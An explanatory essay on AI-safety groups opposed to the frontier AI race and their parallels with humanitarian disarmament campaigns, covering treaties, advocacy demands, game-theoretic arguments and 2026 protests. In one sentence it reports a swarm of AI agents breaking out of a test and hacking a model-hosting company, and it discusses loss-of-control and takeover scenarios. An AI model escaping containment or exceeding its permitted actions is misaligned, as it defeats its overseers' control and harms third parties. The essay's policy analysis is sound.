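# Opponents of the AI race within AI safety and their affinity with disarmament campaigners

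## The disarmament movement and the two wings of AI safety

The AI race is the competition among companies, and increasingly among states, to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. It particularly alarms the AI safety community, a loose collection of researchers, organisations and funders whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Members of this community disagree about what to do. The anti-race groups want governments to pause, halt or ban frontier development by international agreement. The lead-preserving strategists think safety depends on the United States and its allies staying ahead, especially of China, and using the lead to build carefully.

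Humanitarian disarmament is a movement of charities, human rights organisations, war survivors and sympathetic governments that seeks to ban or restrict weapons because of the harm they do to people. It began outside the AI safety community and is older than most of it. The movement has won treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and since 2012 it has campaigned against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Disarmament campaigners and anti-race groups both appear to want a treaty that stops a dangerous technology before it spreads, but how alike they are depends on what each is trying to prevent.

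### What humanitarian disarmament is

*Humanitarian Disarmament* (Docherty, Pytlak and colleagues, 2023), a short guide from inside the movement, defines the approach as an effort to prevent and repair the human and environmental harm that arms cause, by setting norms and getting states to carry them out. The approach puts the security of people before that of states. It gives repair as much attention as prevention, and the movement's treaties typically oblige governments to clear contaminated land and help the injured.

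The landmine campaign became a model for later disarmament campaigns. Soldiers and civilians alike can set off an antipersonnel mine, even years after the fighting stops. Governments first restricted mines, without banning them, in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. According to Project Ploughshares, in *Regulating new tools of warfare*, observers at first considered the agreement a failure. Campaigners formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992, and four years later like-minded governments, led by Canada, opened separate talks that included the campaigners. These talks led to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits member states from making, stockpiling, transferring or using antipersonnel mines and requires them to destroy the ones they have. Garcia (2015), in *Humanitarian security regimes*, draws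 attention to the negotiators' decision to leave the existing multilateral forums. This freed them from the consensus rule, which lets a single unwilling state hold up a text.

The same method worked for cluster munitions, which scatter dozens or hundreds of small explosives over a wide area. Many of these fail to go off and lie there like mines. The Cluster Munition Coalition was formed in 2003, talks began in 2007, this time led by Norway, and the convention followed in 2008. Garcia notes that the weapons were vital to the doctrine of NATO members and that Russia, China and the United States were the biggest producers. The campaigners argued that the harm to civilians outweighed the military use, and enough governments accepted the argument to make a treaty without those three countries.

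Nuclear weapons were a much harder target, since the states that own them treat them as the foundation of their security. From 2010 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) and a number of governments focused on the weapons' effects, such as burns, fallout and displacement, rather than deterrence. The UN General Assembly voted in 2016 to negotiate a ban, and states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize. The treaty entered into force in 2021, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

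Campaigners argue that a ban is worthwhile even if the states that own the weapon ignore it, because treaties create a stigma that affects governments that never sign. An activist in Geneva told Garcia, "They may not join the treaty, but the treaty will join them." She also records the sceptical view that states will not give up freedom over arms at the core of their security, and that great powers lose little by staying out.

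Recent events give the sceptics some support. For *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic interviewed fourteen campaigners about the state of the movement and found them under strain. In 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty. Lithuania also left the cluster munition convention, and Ukraine suspended its operation of the mine ban, which the clinic considers unlawful. All six countries border Russia and cited national security. However, the clinic also reports that 94 member states have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines since the treaty took effect. The clinic is part of the movement it describes, so it has little reason to exaggerate the withdrawals. The record suggests that most members follow the norm, but that governments stop following it when they fear invasion.

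### How it differs from arms control

Governments are more comfortable with arms control, in which rivals agree to limit weapons to make their relations more stable, without necessarily rejecting the weapons themselves. Its early theorists said so openly. The economist Thomas Schelling's *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) describes an approach that treats deterrence as the basis of security policy and tries to improve it by making each side's retaliatory forces safer from attack and less prone to accident. This need not involve literal disarmament. A year later, Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote the most widely used definition, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They presented arms control as an extension of military strategy, based on enemies' shared interest in avoiding a war neither wants and in limiting the costs and risks of their competition.

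A case of the kind Schelling discussed shows how the two traditions differ. A missile that can destroy a city but cannot hit the enemy's missiles in their silos is useless for a disarming first strike, so it gives neither side a reason to panic and shoot early. On Schelling's reasoning, this "inhumane" weapon is the stabilising one. A humanitarian campaigner would consider it about as bad as a weapon can be, because it can threaten only civilians.

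Stability agreements and humanitarian treaties also differ in who negotiates them. The stability agreements that Project Ploughshares lists, including the 1963 hotline agreement and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, were deals between the United States and the Soviet Union. Humanitarian treaties are open to every state. Charities, survivors and the Red Cross help shape them, and countries that have never owned the weapon have as much say as those that do. Garcia describes these treaties as rules about everyone's security, whereas traditional arms control has focused on the security of the states that possess the arms.

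*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), a historical essay, ties the aims of arms agreements to beliefs about what causes war. People who blame arms industries and militarist culture want disarmament. People who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability. People who blame aggressive states want advantage, meaning terms that keep weapons from dangerous countries and preserve the military edge of trustworthy ones. Only the disarmers see racing itself as the problem. Those who seek stability can accept a build-up as long as both sides' deterrents stay secure, and those who seek advantage may simply want the right side to win. The essay argues that seeking advantage has a respectable logic and is more than a cynical ploy. The strategists who want to preserve a lead in AI hold a similar position.

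Humanitarian disarmament fits the scheme imperfectly, because it starts with injured people and needs no theory of what causes war. Some of its members do have such a theory. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) lists arms racing and war profiteering among its reasons for opposing all military use of AI. The larger organisations argue more narrowly and treat an arms race chiefly as a reason to hurry. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the Stop Killer Robots campaign issued a joint appeal in November 2026 (Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026)). They cited accelerating military investment in AI as grounds for opening treaty talks at once, before armed forces come to depend on the weapons, and did not suggest waiting for a balance between the rivals.

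The two traditions are still compatible. Both contributed to the conventions against biological and chemical weapons, since governments found those weapons repugnant and also wanted to keep them from spreading. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic now advises campaigners to tell governments that a ban keeps a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal, an argument that would have been familiar to Cold War negotiators. But the campaigners use it to win over defence ministries, and their own reason for wanting the ban is still to protect the weapon's victims.

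### Stop Killer Robots

The movement's work on AI runs mainly through Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that formed in October 2012 and launched publicly the following year. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the coalition ended that year with 301 member organisations in 76 countries, a tenth more than the year before. The total measures breadth more than strength, since Amnesty International, with over seven million supporters, and a small national charity each count as one member.

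A steering committee of nine organisations directs Stop Killer Robots: Amnesty, Human Rights Watch, the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Mines Action Canada, the British weapons-law specialists Article 36, the scientists and lawyers of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a Latin American network, and two smaller bodies from Egypt and Nigeria. The campaign's *About Us* page lists twelve members, adding Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International and the Buddhist organisation Soka Gakkai International. Several members worked on the landmine and cluster munition campaigns, and Human Rights Watch coordinated Stop Killer Robots until 2021. In 2025 the campaign became independent of Mines Action Canada, which had handled its money and staff, and set up a secretariat in Geneva.

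The campaign's main aim is a legally binding treaty on autonomous weapons. As Docherty and colleagues describe it, the treaty would ban systems that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and would separately ban systems that target people. It would regulate all other autonomous weapons to keep them within human control. For instance, a naval gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would presumably be regulated rather than banned. Members of the CCW have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and the campaign hoped their Review Conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 would produce a negotiating mandate.

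This design depends heavily on the phrase "meaningful human control". The campaigners mean that a person must understand, decide on and answer for each use of force. The annual report links the idea to responsibility and accountability but doesn't specify how much time or information the person needs, and the difficult cases depend on this. Suppose software produces a list of people to attack and an officer approves each name after looking at it for a few seconds. Formally, a human has made the decision, so the software is not an autonomous weapon, but the officer may not have exercised any real control.

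In 2025 the campaign widened its mandate to cover cases like this one. It had previously dealt only with autonomous weapons, and it added AI-enabled targeting systems, decision-support systems (software that recommends targets or actions to a human commander) and the automation of harm by armed actors in general. The treaty remains its primary objective. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director, writes in the annual report that the campaign hopes new norms in related areas will add to the pressure on the treaty talks. The campaign was clearly concerned about the war in Gaza, and late in the year it published an interview about Lavender and Habsora, two decision-support systems reportedly used against Palestinians there.

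The campaign's wider mandate rests on an idea it calls digital dehumanisation. In a submission to the UN on military AI, Stop Killer Robots defines this as reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions, or take actions, that harm them. *Emerging tech and AI* places weapons at the far end of a range that begins with targeted advertising and runs through policing and border control. The campaign writes there, "For machines there is no difference between a 'who' and a 'what'." At each point in the range, a machine sorts people by profile, and a person who matches the wrong profile has no one to appeal to.

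The campaign bases two arguments on this idea. The first is that AI systems inevitably reproduce racism, sexism and other prejudice, so automated force will fall hardest on people who are already marginalised. An opponent can answer that soldiers are prejudiced too, and that a well-tested machine might do better. The second is that a machine deciding whom to kill crosses a moral line however well it chooses, because it lacks compassion and cannot understand what a life is. Improved accuracy would not answer this second argument, which gives the demand for human control most of its force.

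A newer phrase, "the pipeline of harm", turns the idea into a programme of work. On this account, harm begins when someone collects personal data without informed consent. Others then misuse the data for control, and finally it feeds a weapon's algorithm that can pick out individuals for attack. Privacy International's *Data and Privacy in Autonomous Weapons Systems* argues that a treaty on these weapons should contain data protection safeguards, because the systems depend on collecting and processing personal data on a large scale to find their targets. The phrase also gives the campaign a reason to look at civilian AI, which it used to leave alone, although van Rooijen adds that the campaign does not intend to become the expert on every stage.

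### The AI safety community and its split

A cheap autonomous drone with crude image recognition would be enough to do what Stop Killer Robots fears. The AI safety community, by contrast, worries about systems becoming so capable that nobody can reliably control them. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI that would exceed human ability at essentially all cognitive tasks.

For a time this worry united the community. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, and the heads of three companies building the technology: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario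 Amodei of Anthropic. Scientists at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, as did Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, though one signature is weak evidence of interest from the disarmament field.

The coalition could be so wide because the sentence named a danger but no remedy. Signatories could believe that the answer was to stop building AI, or to build it first and more carefully than anyone else. A second statement, in October 2025, removed that ambiguity by calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Hinton and Bengio signed both statements, while Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed only the first.

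The main organisations opposed to the AI race vary considerably in size and style. Much of what follows comes from *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, which the AI newsletter Transformer published in November 2025.

- PauseAI is a network of local groups that the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023; it wants a temporary pause on training the most powerful general systems and holds small, lawful protests outside company offices.
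- Stop AI, which Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded in 2024, practises civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI.
- Stop the AI Race is a protest campaign that presses the leading companies to promise to stop if the others stop too.
- ControlAI grew out of the AI start-up Conjecture in 2023 and works on legislators; it has persuaded British MPs and Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.
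- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, spent about two decades on the theory of keeping advanced AI under control and now argues for an international halt.
- The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the open letter of March 2023 that inspired PauseAI's demand, and organised the October 2025 statement.

The groups have no central coordination and are often at odds. According to PauseAI, Stop AI was formed because PauseAI's leaders would not let its founders carry out illegal protests, and PauseAI's American branch says it has not worked with the group since. Stop AI protesters have interrupted an event with Bengio and shouted abuse at a conference of effective altruists, whose philanthropic movement funds much AI safety work. ControlAI does not organise demonstrations, but it too is scathing about the established safety organisations and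 their largest funder, Coefficient Giving. Transformer discloses that it takes money from Coefficient Giving and that FLI supports its publisher, so it is not a disinterested source on these disputes, although most of them have taken place in public. In November 2025 Stop AI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague. It denounced him and alerted the authorities and the AI companies.

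Most people in these groups oppose the attempt to build general systems that match or surpass people, not AI as a whole. After the guide appeared, supporters of PauseAI wrote in to object to the label "anti-AI", and one pointed out that many members consider themselves techno-optimists. A disarmament campaigner, by contrast, may have no view on building general systems but strong views on facial recognition.

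The lead-preserving strategists are harder to list because they seldom organise as a named group. They tend to work inside AI companies, think tanks and government, where they have less need to campaign publicly. Amodei has made the best-known case for this position from within the industry. He takes the danger as seriously as the 2023 statement implies, and fears that if careful developers in democracies hold back, less careful ones or authoritarian governments will build powerful AI first.

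The two wings are the ends of a range, and many people in the AI safety community stand somewhere between them. A researcher can support limits on selling advanced chips to China this year and hope for a treaty with China later. Another may think a halt would be right but impossible, and so work on making the leading company's models safer. Some would accept a pause only if inspectors could verify it, so their view on racing depends on the state of inspection technology. People in this middle ground tend to base their positions more on forecasts, such as whether China will agree and how much time is left, than on principle.

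By 2026 a middle position had become harder to hold. The October statement called for a prohibition and sought individual signatures, so declining to sign was itself a kind of answer. Then, early in the year, the US Department of Defense and Anthropic fell out publicly over the limits that the company wanted to keep on military use of its models, including in autonomous weapons. Until then, people could favour an American lead in AI without asking very closely what the American armed forces would do with it. The dispute also drew the AI safety debate into autonomous weapons, an issue on which Stop Killer Robots had campaigned for more than a decade.

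## What opponents of the race argue

The anti-race groups disagree about how much AI a halt should cover and what would have to happen before governments could lift it. These disagreements are easy to miss because supporters of different groups often march together under the same slogans, but they matter when someone has to draft a law or treaty.

### Four demands

PauseAI (2024) proposed to halt the training of any general AI system more powerful than GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The pause would cover any model that had more than a trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers), took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or was likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Every UN member state would sign a treaty. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve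 large training runs, and inspectors would look for secret ones by tracking chips, monitoring electricity use and visiting data centres. Narrow systems, such as software that looks for cancer in medical images, would be exempt.

Companies soon trained models more powerful than GPT-4, which made that limit awkward to defend. By February 2025 PauseAI (2025) had dropped GPT-4 from its opening demand and was asking for a "temporary pause". The pause might become permanent, because the group accepts that controlling advanced AI may be impossible, in which case it thinks nobody should ever train such systems. It would also consider limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving chips, because falling costs might one day let someone train a superintelligence on a home computer.

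On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will build it "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) called it a ban. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban in the usual sense and described it as a demand for adequate safety measures. But the condition about public support goes beyond safety, because the prohibition would still cover a superintelligence that every scientist judged safe if most people did not want it.

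The list of signatories is unusually mixed. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), it includes Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the Pope. Beatrice Fihn, the former head of ICAN, also signed. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* interpreted the inclusion of Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck as an attempt to reach Trump's supporters. The total has since reached at least 71,390, including 5,000 who signed through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

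FLI published a poll of Americans alongside the statement. In it, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and only 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but that figure includes everyone who was undecided or wanted only mild rules. The 64% is a better guide to public opposition, though it comes from an organisation with a stake in the result.

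ControlAI wants to ban superintelligence and leave the rest of AI alone. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026) that merely slowing down would do nothing about the risk of extinction. He considers AI in general vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness, so his ban would exempt military AI, which disarmament campaigners are unlikely to welcome. He wants a coalition of strong countries rather than a global regulator. Its members would ban superintelligence at home, seek agreements with other states, and use deterrence and their control of advanced chips to stop anyone else from building it.

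Stop AI has the simplest demand. In *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence* (Campbell, 2025), its co-founder Sam Kirchner, interviewed outside OpenAI's offices, wanted a permanent ban on both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a person. This limit is lower than the ones FLI and ControlAI set. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* covered an earlier protest, in February 2025, at which police arrested three people. One protester said that the companies should never build a smarter-than-human system without proof that it would stay safe forever, and that they had no such proof. This demand is technically conditional too, since proof would satisfy it, but nobody is likely to produce that proof.

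All four demands are stricter than the calls for a slower pace that became common in the autumn of 2026. Miotti was partly replying to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had just called for "pacing" AI development. Team Human's petition, *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Online video creators are promoting it, and the Center for AI Safety has promised to take it to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. A slowdown need not rule out superintelligence, and a government could support a slowdown while still hoping that its own companies build it first.

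### The suicide race

Tegmark, who also does AI research at MIT, made a detailed case against racing in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He was replying to the entente strategy, a proposal for a coalition of democracies to gain a decisive lead in AI and then offer others a share of the benefits on its terms.

He begins by arguing that if the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety to get there first.

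Tegmark then argues that AGI, whenever it arrives, will probably come before anyone knows how to control it. Over the previous decade, forecasters had moved their estimates for AGI much closer, while controlling it had turned out harder than many researchers expected. Much of what companies called alignment (making an AI's goals match human interests) consisted of training language models not to say harmful things, which Tegmark thinks is quite different from training them not to want harmful things. He also expected the first AGI to be a hybrid, with a language model connected to memory, databases and other software, and thought research on controlling hybrids had barely begun.

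The last step in the opponents' argument is that an AGI nobody controls would take over. Tegmark cites Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. He also points out that Amodei and other supporters of the entente acknowledge the danger but predict that they will not lose control themselves.

If all this is right, it makes no difference who finishes first. The winner of an ordinary arms race is better off than the loser, but in what Tegmark calls a suicide race, both sides lose massively if either of them finishes.

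The argument depends mostly on the claim that companies will build AGI before they learn to control it. If they learn to control it first, this becomes an ordinary arms race again, and wanting to win it is reasonable. Tegmark challenged his critics to publish a plan for controlling a hybrid AGI. One reader responded by proposing to train models on large synthetic datasets that show human values. That is a research idea that has not yet been demonstrated, but Tegmark's own evidence is inconclusive, because the lack of a plan in 2024 is weak evidence about how long it would take to find one.

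He gives less argument for the claim about China. Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, offers some support in *Panda vs. Eagle* (2024), where he thought that the more cautious voices in Beijing were winning for the time being. President Xi Jinping had written a letter praising Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who warns about AI risk, and had raised the subject at a meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Brakel also named two influential figures who opposed restraint, including the science minister. These signs from 2024 suggest interest in AI safety but fall well short of showing that China would sign an agreement.

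Brakel's other argument applies even if AGI turns out to be controllable. He was answering Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wanted the United States to build superintelligence before China because it would give a decisive military advantage. Brakel replied that if this is true, a country about to fall behind has a strong reason to attack first. He thought China and Russia would probably do so, and that the race could lead to the brink of nuclear war.

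Tegmark's alternative is to go ahead at full speed with what he calls tool AI, meaning controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. He thinks it could provide nearly all the benefits people hope for, including new medicines and safer roads. Each country would set safety standards for AI like those it already has for drugs and aircraft, and AGI would fail them until someone showed how to control it. He counts today's military AI as tool AI, arguing that commanders do not want to lose control of it, so his plan would presumably permit many autonomous weapons. The United States and China would adopt their standards separately, out of self-interest, and then cooperate in "strong-arming the rest of the world" into doing the same.

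The plan therefore depends on each country wanting to stop regardless of what the other does. A country might well want to if it believed Tegmark's whole argument, but might not if it believed only part of it.

### A worked example

A small game shows how much depends on the size of the risk and who adds to it. The author chose the numbers for illustration, and none of the groups has proposed them.

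Two countries each decide whether to race or halt. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 5. If both halt, each gets 6 from the safer AI it can still build. A catastrophe is worth −100 to both countries, whoever caused it. The table shows one country's expected result from racing and from halting under three assumptions about the risk of catastrophe.

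| Risk of catastrophe | If the rival halts | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| None | Race 10, halt 6 | Race 5, halt 0 |
| 10% if anyone races | Race −1, halt 6 | Race −5.5, halt −10 |
| 10% if one country races, 20% if both do | Race −1, halt 6 | Race −16, halt −10 |

If there is no risk of catastrophe, racing is the better move for each country whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 5 each, although they would get 6 each if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither country can escape it on its own.

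Now suppose that any racing, by one country or both, carries the same risk p. If its rival halts, a country that races can expect 10(1 − p) − 100p, or 10 − 110p. Once p exceeds 4/110, about 3.6%, this is less than the 6 it would get by halting too, so halting is the better choice. If its rival races, halting doesn't remove the risk. Halting then gives −100p and racing gives 5(1 − p) − 100p, so racing is better by 5(1 − p) unless catastrophe is certain. Both countries would prefer a mutual halt, but neither wants to be the only one to stop. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

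The example also shows how confident a country needs to be that its rival will halt before it should halt too. At a 10% risk, it should halt if it thinks there is at least a 39% chance that its rival will. At a 5% risk, that threshold rises to about 76%. At a 50% risk, it drops below 5%, so a government that shared the gloomiest forecasts would halt even if it had very little trust in its rival.

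Suppose instead that a lone racer carries a 10% risk, and that the risk rises when both countries race because each has less time for safety work. If the rival races, halting still gives −10, and racing is worse than that once the combined risk passes 15/105, or 14.3%. So if the second racer adds more than about 4.3 percentage points, halting is best whatever the rival does, and neither country needs a promise from the other before it halts. Two racers with independent 10% chances of causing a catastrophe would pass this threshold, since together they carry a 19% risk. But if the race ends when the first country finishes, only one of them gets the chance to cause a catastrophe, and the second racer might add very little risk.

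Defenders of a lead would object most to the 0 for losing. If they expect an authoritarian winner to impose permanent rule on everyone else, losing might be worth −50. Two racers could then expect −20 each, and the second would have to add nearly 34 points of risk before halting became the best response to a rival that races. One reader of Tegmark's essay saw this as the main disagreement, and suspected that Amodei considers permanent authoritarianism much more likely than a loss of control. Defenders would also question the 6 for a mutual halt, because it becomes a 0 if a rival secretly cheats. Many of them would say that a careful leader carries a smaller risk than a careless one, so it is wrong to use the same p for every racer.

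Opponents of the race would dispute other numbers. Many would think −100 far too mild for human extinction, and at −1,000 the 3.6% threshold falls to 0.4%. They would raise the payoff of 6, since they expect tool AI to provide most of the benefits. They would also deny that anyone would receive the payoff of 10, because no one wins by building an uncontrolled machine. Both sides might accept the structure of the game and still reach opposite conclusions.

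Opponents of the race make different assumptions about whether a country has reason to halt alone. Tegmark's separate national standards make sense if halting is best whatever the rival does. PauseAI assumes that countries need assurance that others will pause too, arguing that nobody can expect a country to pause for long and risk its competitive advantage if others carry on. Enikos' *«Stop The AI Race»* reported that Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer at a San Francisco protest, described the same problem to AFP. He said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does. Tegmark had borrowed a line from the film *WarGames*, "the only winning move is not to play", and one of his readers said that the winning move is agreement, which is probably the best short correction.

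Critics often accuse the anti-race groups of wanting the United States to stop alone. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on the blog Astral Codex Ten, one speaker keeps proposing a mutual pause while the other keeps attacking a unilateral one. It quotes PauseAI, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher David Krueger, all of whom make a halt depend on other countries joining. Krueger wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China and then everyone else. The accusation is mostly unfair, but it has some basis, because PauseAI's 2024 proposal also urged individual countries, the United States above all, to pause "right now".

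Stop the AI Race has tried to assure each company that the others would pause too by asking them all to make the same promise. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes its wording, under which each company would pause only if every other major lab in the world "credibly does the same". The group's website mentions an interview in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded "I think so" to the idea of a collective pause. The promise would commit a company to little, since a single refusal anywhere in the world releases all the others, and the groups would still have to find someone to check that the pause was credible. It would at least show which companies are unwilling to stop on any terms.

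### Two camps

After the 2025 statement, Tegmark divided the AI safety community into two camps in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B does not want to race. People in Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B closely matches the anti-race groups. Camp A includes the lead-preserving strategists, but also people who care more about which company wins than which country.

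Tegmark had personally invited the heads of the American frontier AI companies to sign the statement, without success. He did not think that people's employers determined their views, since someone at a leading company had told him he would sign if he were not afraid for his career. He also claimed that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding safety standards. That contrast has become less accurate. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that Michaël Trazzi, the organiser of Stop the AI Race, said at a march in September 2026 that industry leaders had asked the US government to regulate AI and that it had rebuffed them.

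Many people who replied found the division too crude. One wanted to separate those who would never build superintelligence from those who would build it once it was safe. Others answered that both groups want a halt now and can argue about the rest later. Someone else proposed a third group, who are unsure whether researchers can make superintelligence safe or governments can stop the race, and so want to fund both efforts. Another participant called this group "fake", claiming that most people who profess the position support racing in practice. At least one participant worried that naming two camps would harden them. A supporter welcomed the split because the old alliance had joined people with opposite aims.

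The critics have a point that some individuals fit neither camp well. One participant used to think that good people should build superintelligence before someone evil did, but gave up that view after learning how hard alignment is. This person now supports Camp B but expects it to fail, and so works on ways to stop Camp A from killing everyone. The division works better for policy demands, because a government either permits companies to develop superintelligence or forbids it.

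An OpenAI employee raised two more practical objections. The first was that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is or how to distinguish work on it from work on AI in general. The campaigners themselves define it differently. FLI's statement refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all cognitive tasks", but its announcement refers to "most cognitive tasks", which a system could presumably manage sooner. Miotti uses the term for swarms of fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human can control. Under his definition, a company could argue that its system is not superintelligence because the company controls it.

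Tegmark answers that lawyers and experts can settle the wording once there is political will, as they did with laws against child pornography. The comparison is weak because those legislators knew of plenty of examples, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence and the law has to stop it from ever appearing. Inspectors would probably need a measurable substitute, such as the amount of computation used in training. PauseAI chose such a measure, and within a couple of years it covered ordinary commercial models.

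The employee's other objection was that a prohibition would drive companies or governments to develop AI in secret. Someone replied that the statement does not mention laws, and that in 1975 biologists observed a moratorium on recombinant DNA research through consensus alone. That moratorium involved a small profession with little money at stake, so it is only modestly encouraging. A better reply is that large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. This holds only while training stays expensive, and PauseAI expects it to get cheaper.

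Two refusals to sign had less to do with technology. One person had signed the 2023 statement on extinction but objected to making the decision depend on public approval, because the public had once opposed smallpox vaccination and seat belts. A self-described member of Camp A complained that Yudkowsky had called for a worldwide ban, while Russia was at war in Europe, without explaining how governments would negotiate it. MIRI has since begun to answer that complaint with a draft agreement, published in May 2026 and inspired by the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera* noted.

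### Protests and bills in 2026

The movement held street protests more often in 2026 than before, usually small ones. In late February, PauseAI and a new British group, Pull the Plug, marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* put the peak crowd at about 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen people.

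Many of the protesters talked mainly about data centres, the theft of artists' work and the power of technology companies, rather than extinction. Irina Tavera, a PauseAI organiser, gave a speech on the dangers of autonomous weapons, which research by Social Change Lab found were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. But the protesters whom Transformer asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had not been following it, though it was major news that week.

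Stop the AI Race held four protests in San Francisco between March and November. In March, nearly 200 people marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, according to Futurism. Financial Express reported about 400 people at the march on 11 July, while Hindustan Times, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reported over 200. Africanews reported only dozens of protesters on 17 September, when a technology conference next to Anthropic's offices had brought some 43,000 people to the city.

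About 150 people protested in San Francisco on 14 November. By then the group was addressing governments as well as companies, and the protesters wanted Trump and Xi, who were due to meet the following Thursday, to negotiate a treaty banning superintelligence. They chanted that they did not want a war of robots, and one carried a placard calling AI a weapon of mass destruction. The organisers had arranged gatherings in about twenty cities that day, and about 100 people marched in Paris. Hundreds marched in London over a weekend that month to demand a pause, according to Yeni Şafak.

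These figures do not show steady growth in San Francisco, where the group is best known. Recruitment shows growth more clearly. PauseAI had groups in 17 countries by the autumn. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, its volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They reached 681 in the September week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. People who sign up during a scare may not stay.

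Nearly 300 people attended FLI's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. The event grew out of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles that FLI, ControlAI and PauseAI had endorsed in March alongside trade unions and Christian organisations. Senator Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other, but WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) found little agreement between them on what to do. Sanders wanted Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty. Bannon, who had signed FLI's statement, wanted to stop any exchange of chips or knowledge with China and remove Chinese nationals from American labs. On China, he was closer to the lead-preserving strategists than to most of his hosts. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to Stan's *Hit the brakes* (2026).

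Sanders combined several of the groups' demands. He wanted a pause on advanced AI until a new federal regulator was running, and a complete ban on superintelligence. He compared the treaty he hoped for to the nuclear agreement between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. His bill with Representative Greg Casar, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, dealt with the ban. Common Dreams (2026) reported that they had already introduced it, but WKAR quoted Sanders as planning to introduce it the following week. Miotti wrote only that they had announced it.

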